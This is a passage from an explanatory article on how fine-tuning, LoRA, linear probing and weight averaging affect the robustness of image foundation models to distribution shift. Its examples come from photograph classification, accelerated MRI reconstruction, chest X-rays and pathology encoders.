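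The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining datasets, though the benefit of more data eventually levelled off. At their peak, the pretrained networks correctly classified 10% of the images that every other available model got wrong. They had evidently learned something different from the standard networks, rather than learning the same things sooner.

But external accuracy kept rising while effective robustness fell. On the baseline trend in the earlier worked example, a network that scores 0.80 internally and 0.75 externally has five points of effective robustness. If further training raises those scores to 0.90 and 0.82, its effective robustness falls to zero, but its external accuracy is seven points higher. A hospital might gladly accept this network, even though its external accuracy is now only what the trend predicts from its internal accuracy. Kumar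 and colleagues' result is more worrying because their fine-tuned networks ended with lower external accuracy than the probes.

Feature distortion can't fully explain what Andreassen and colleagues saw. Their results were much the same when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged, and a linear probe on CLIP also had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Fitting a head to one dataset's labels may be enough to remove the advantage. Zero-shot CLIP kept its effective robustness, and so did a network pretrained on JFT's labels when the researchers matched JFT's categories to ImageNet's without further training. They tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high accuracy, and none worked.

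### When more pretraining data means a larger loss

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that the encoders with the most pretraining data withstood fine-tuning worst. They fine-tuned each model on one of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons and artificially corrupted photographs, and tested it on the other seven. They repeated this for every variant and averaged the change in accuracy.

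The table shows that change, in percentage points, for one transformer architecture with four kinds of pretraining. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + PQ. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, P and Q together have about 2% as many weights as W, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the network.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | OpenAI's CLIP data (400 million) | LAION-2B (2 billion) |
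|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Probe first, then full fine-tuning | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Linear probe | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Weight averaging | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averaged 61.5% across the eight variants and the ImageNet model averaged 42.7%. After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averaged about 23% on variants it hadn't been fine-tuned on, and the ImageNet model averaged 44%.

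Most of this collapse came from the training settings. Hwang and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. When they switched to AdamW, another common optimiser, with a rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The two CLIP-style models were still the least robust with this architecture. The supervised models never collapsed, which suggests that the problem is specific to contrastive pretraining at very large scale rather than common to large datasets in general.

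Training the head first barely helped the CLIP-style models because none of them started with a random head. All the models in the table had already been trained on ImageNet and kept that classifier. The mechanism Kumar and colleagues describe therefore can't account for most of the loss. Hwang and colleagues also looked for a single layer that caused the loss. One layer in the sixth block changed unusually much, but freezing it increased the average loss to 50.1 points.

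The amount of labelled data mattered a great deal. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and its variants. Hospitals often have only a few hundred labelled cases, so they have reason to be careful with large vision-language models. The result gives them less reason to distrust RETFound or RAD-DINO, which were pretrained on images alone, about a million at most.

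LoRA isn't reliably safe either, because changing fewer weights doesn't guarantee that a network's behaviour changes less. In a second experiment, which replaced the ImageNet head with a classifier built from text descriptions, the LAION-2B model lost 52.5 points with LoRA and 37.4 with full fine-tuning.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging, also known as WiSE-FT, needs no change to the fine-tuning itself. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for the weights afterwards, the averaged network has the weights

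θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁,

where α runs from 0 (the original network) to 1 (the fine-tuned one). The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either.

In the two-property example, the starting network is the linear probe and the other is the fully fine-tuned version. Halfway between them, v is about 1.62 and the weight on x₁ is about 1.30, which gives a score of 2.11x₁ + 1.62x₂. The external image scores 3.74, much closer to the correct 4 than the fine-tuned network's 3.25, but there is a small error at the training hospital, where the multiplier on x₁ should be 2 rather than 2.11.

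In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, averaging gave better results than full fine-tuning for all four kinds of pretraining in the table. It increased a small gain with one ImageNet collection and turned a loss into a gain with the other. For LAION-2B, it removed less than half of the loss, and a linear probe did far better. But a linear probe tends to learn less about the dataset it is fitted to, so a hospital that needs the accuracy of full fine-tuning may still prefer averaging.

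Averaging the original and fine-tuned networks raises two practical problems in medicine. The original network needs a working head, and an image-only encoder such as RAD-DINO has none, so a developer would have to train a probe first. The developer must also choose α. The value that scores best on internal data will often be near 1, because full fine-tuning usually does best there. If the developer chooses α on images from the new hospital instead, those images are no longer an untouched external test.

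### Training too long on one kind of MRI scan

Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, found a related loss in networks that reconstruct images instead of diagnosing disease. An accelerated MRI scan saves time by recording only part of the usual signal, a quarter in most of these experiments. A network then estimates the full image. Lin and Heckel scored each estimate by its structural similarity to an image from a complete scan, with 1 being a perfect match.

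Lin and Heckel trained a network on one type of brain scan for 60 passes through the data and tested it on knee scans along the way. For about 15 passes it improved on both. After that it continued to improve slightly on brains but got worse on knees. Another network in the study reconstructed knee images with more blur and artefacts after 60 passes than after 15. Lin and Heckel call this distributional overfitting. Ordinary overfitting lowers the score on internal test data, but here that score kept rising, so a developer with data from only one source would not detect the problem.

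The effect appeared in all three architectures tested, and a different optimiser didn't prevent it. These networks had not been pretrained on a large general collection, which suggests that long training on a narrow source can reduce performance elsewhere even when there is no foundation model to damage.

Stopping early helped here. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues, who claim only that stopping early can't match a linear probe. Andreassen and colleagues saw a different pattern on photographs. External accuracy was still rising when effective robustness began to fall, so stopping early would have lowered accuracy on both internal and external images. Whether to stop early therefore depends on the shift, and a developer needs some external images to find out.

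Training on varied data was the more dependable remedy. When Lin and Heckel combined scans of different body parts, contrasts or magnet strengths, the networks had higher effective robustness than those trained on the best single source. Mixing degrees of acceleration also helped. A network trained on scans with 2-, 4-, 8- and 16-fold acceleration scored 0.912 on 3-fold scans, which were absent from its training data. The best network trained on only one of those four settings scored 0.906, and one trained on 3-fold scans scored 0.921.

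In their largest experiment, they trained on 13 datasets with 413,000 image slices and tested on four others. The networks did clearly better on the new datasets than networks trained only on fastMRI, the largest public collection, and no worse on fastMRI. They again stopped training early, so the result reflects both early stopping and more varied training data. It suggests that fine-tuning on labelled cases from several hospitals should be safer than fine-tuning on cases from one. However, reconstructing an image is a more local task than recognising a disease, so performance may carry over to new data more easily.

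In one test, networks trained only on brain scans without abnormalities reconstructed tumours and other lesions as accurately as networks that had also trained on abnormal scans. Lin and Heckel think this shift had little effect because the scanners and anatomy stayed the same and lesions consist of local patterns that also occur in healthy tissue.

### Adapting chest X-ray and pathology models

Fay and colleagues detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by combining MedImageInsight's text and image features without training. When labelled cases were few, this method beat both fine-tuning and a linear probe in both adults and children (by up to 35% in children). Compared with a linear probe, it also improved results across patient groups, by 6% for sex, 17% for age and 10% for race.

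These figures show that training on a small labelled set can work poorly, but they compare methods on the same patients, so they don't show that training at one hospital causes a loss at the next. The untrained combination beat both fine-tuning and the linear probe, so distorted features can't be the only problem. A probe fitted to too few cases is unreliable even if the encoder is unchanged. Avoiding training also has a drawback, because the share of true cases that MedImageInsight detected varied by up to 56% with the wording of the prompt.

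Other medical results are mixed. Fine-tuning didn't help BrainAgeNeXt on Danish scans, but it helped MedImageInsight detect small pneumothoraces in patients without a chest tube. Full fine-tuning can evidently recover information that a probe on frozen features misses, and that benefit may outweigh some distortion.

Low-rank adaptation is a possible compromise. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues report in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* that pathology models trained with a low-rank adapter showed fewer signs of information specific to one dataset. They conclude only that the features "may" be more robust.

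The most direct test would be to train three versions of one encoder on the same hospital's labels, using a probe, a low-rank adapter and full fine-tuning, and then run all three unchanged at several other hospitals. Each version would need its own search over learning rates. Otherwise, a result like Hwang and colleagues' 38-point loss could be due more to the learning rate than to the training method.

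### Fine-tuning that made pathology encoders more robust

Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology encoders, and all ten became more robust by PathoROB's index, with the average rising from 0.72 to 0.87. The index measures whether the similarity between image patches' features depends more on tissue type or on hospital. The table also gives scores (higher is better) on Patho-Bench, a set of tasks such as grading tumours and predicting mutations.

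| Encoder | Robustness index, Camelyon | Robustness index, average | Patho-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.011 → 0.244 | 0.476 → 0.630 | 53.3 → 55.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 → 0.702 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 → 0.872 | 0.622 → 0.885 | 54.5 → 56.7 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 → 0.907 | 0.759 → 0.924 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 → 0.901 | 0.757 → 0.908 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
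| Virchow2 | 0.799 → 0.935 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 55.4 → 56.8 |

The weakest encoders generally gained most, although Phikon's features on Camelyon still reflected the hospital more than the tissue.

Filiot and colleagues also sorted Phikon-v2's Camelyon features into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the hospital and the presence of cancer. They used the adjusted Rand index, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, agreement was 0.46 with the hospital and 0.00 with cancer. Afterwards it was 0.01 with the hospital and 0.67 with cancer. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the encoder hadn't just learned to ignore those laboratories.

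Fine-tuning changed the encoder's earlier layers as well as its final features. In another test, the encoder H-Optimus-0 had to find the same piece of tissue among images from other scanners. Fine-tuning raised its average precision from 0.91 to about 0.99, and the fine-tuned version reached any given precision roughly eight layers earlier than the original. Filiot and colleagues therefore argue that batch correction, which adjusts only the final features, can remove only part of a scanner's effect.

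This fine-tuning had a different purpose from the kind Kumar and colleagues studied. It used no diagnostic labels, and Waiv, the company behind the study, says it aimed to make encoders invariant to scanner and laboratory. But neither the article nor Waiv's public description of the models discloses the training images or the training objective, so outsiders can't tell which made the difference.

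The two-layer model at least shows how such a result is possible. Suppose x and x′ are images of the same tissue from two scanners, and δ = x − x′ is the difference between them. An objective that penalises any difference in their features, ‖Bδ‖², has the gradient

2Bδδᵀ.

Training then shrinks the encoder's response along δ, the direction in which the scanners differ, and leaves its response in perpendicular directions unchanged. Fine-tuning on one scanner's images can't do this, because δ never appears in the data. In a real network, the objective would also need a term that stops the encoder from giving every image the same features. Earlier researchers have used matched scans of this kind to train classifiers on top of frozen encoders, but it is unknown whether Waiv's method uses such scans.

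The accuracy gains are smaller than the 43% average improvement in performance that Filiot and colleagues report over three benchmarks, because that figure measures changes in rank among the 20 original and fine-tuned encoders. The average Patho-Bench score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. On a second benchmark, the average correlation with measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Two of the ten encoders did not improve on the third benchmark. Making the encoders less sensitive to scanners could have reduced their accuracy, but it didn't noticeably do so.

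Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index is only a proxy for reliable diagnosis at a new hospital. Waiv has released the fine-tuned versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k for academic use, so other groups can use them to train a tumour classifier on one hospital's slides and test it at another. They could also check whether the improvement lasts after full fine-tuning on one hospital's labels, which might make the features depend on the scanner again. A linear probe would not carry this risk because it leaves the features unchanged.
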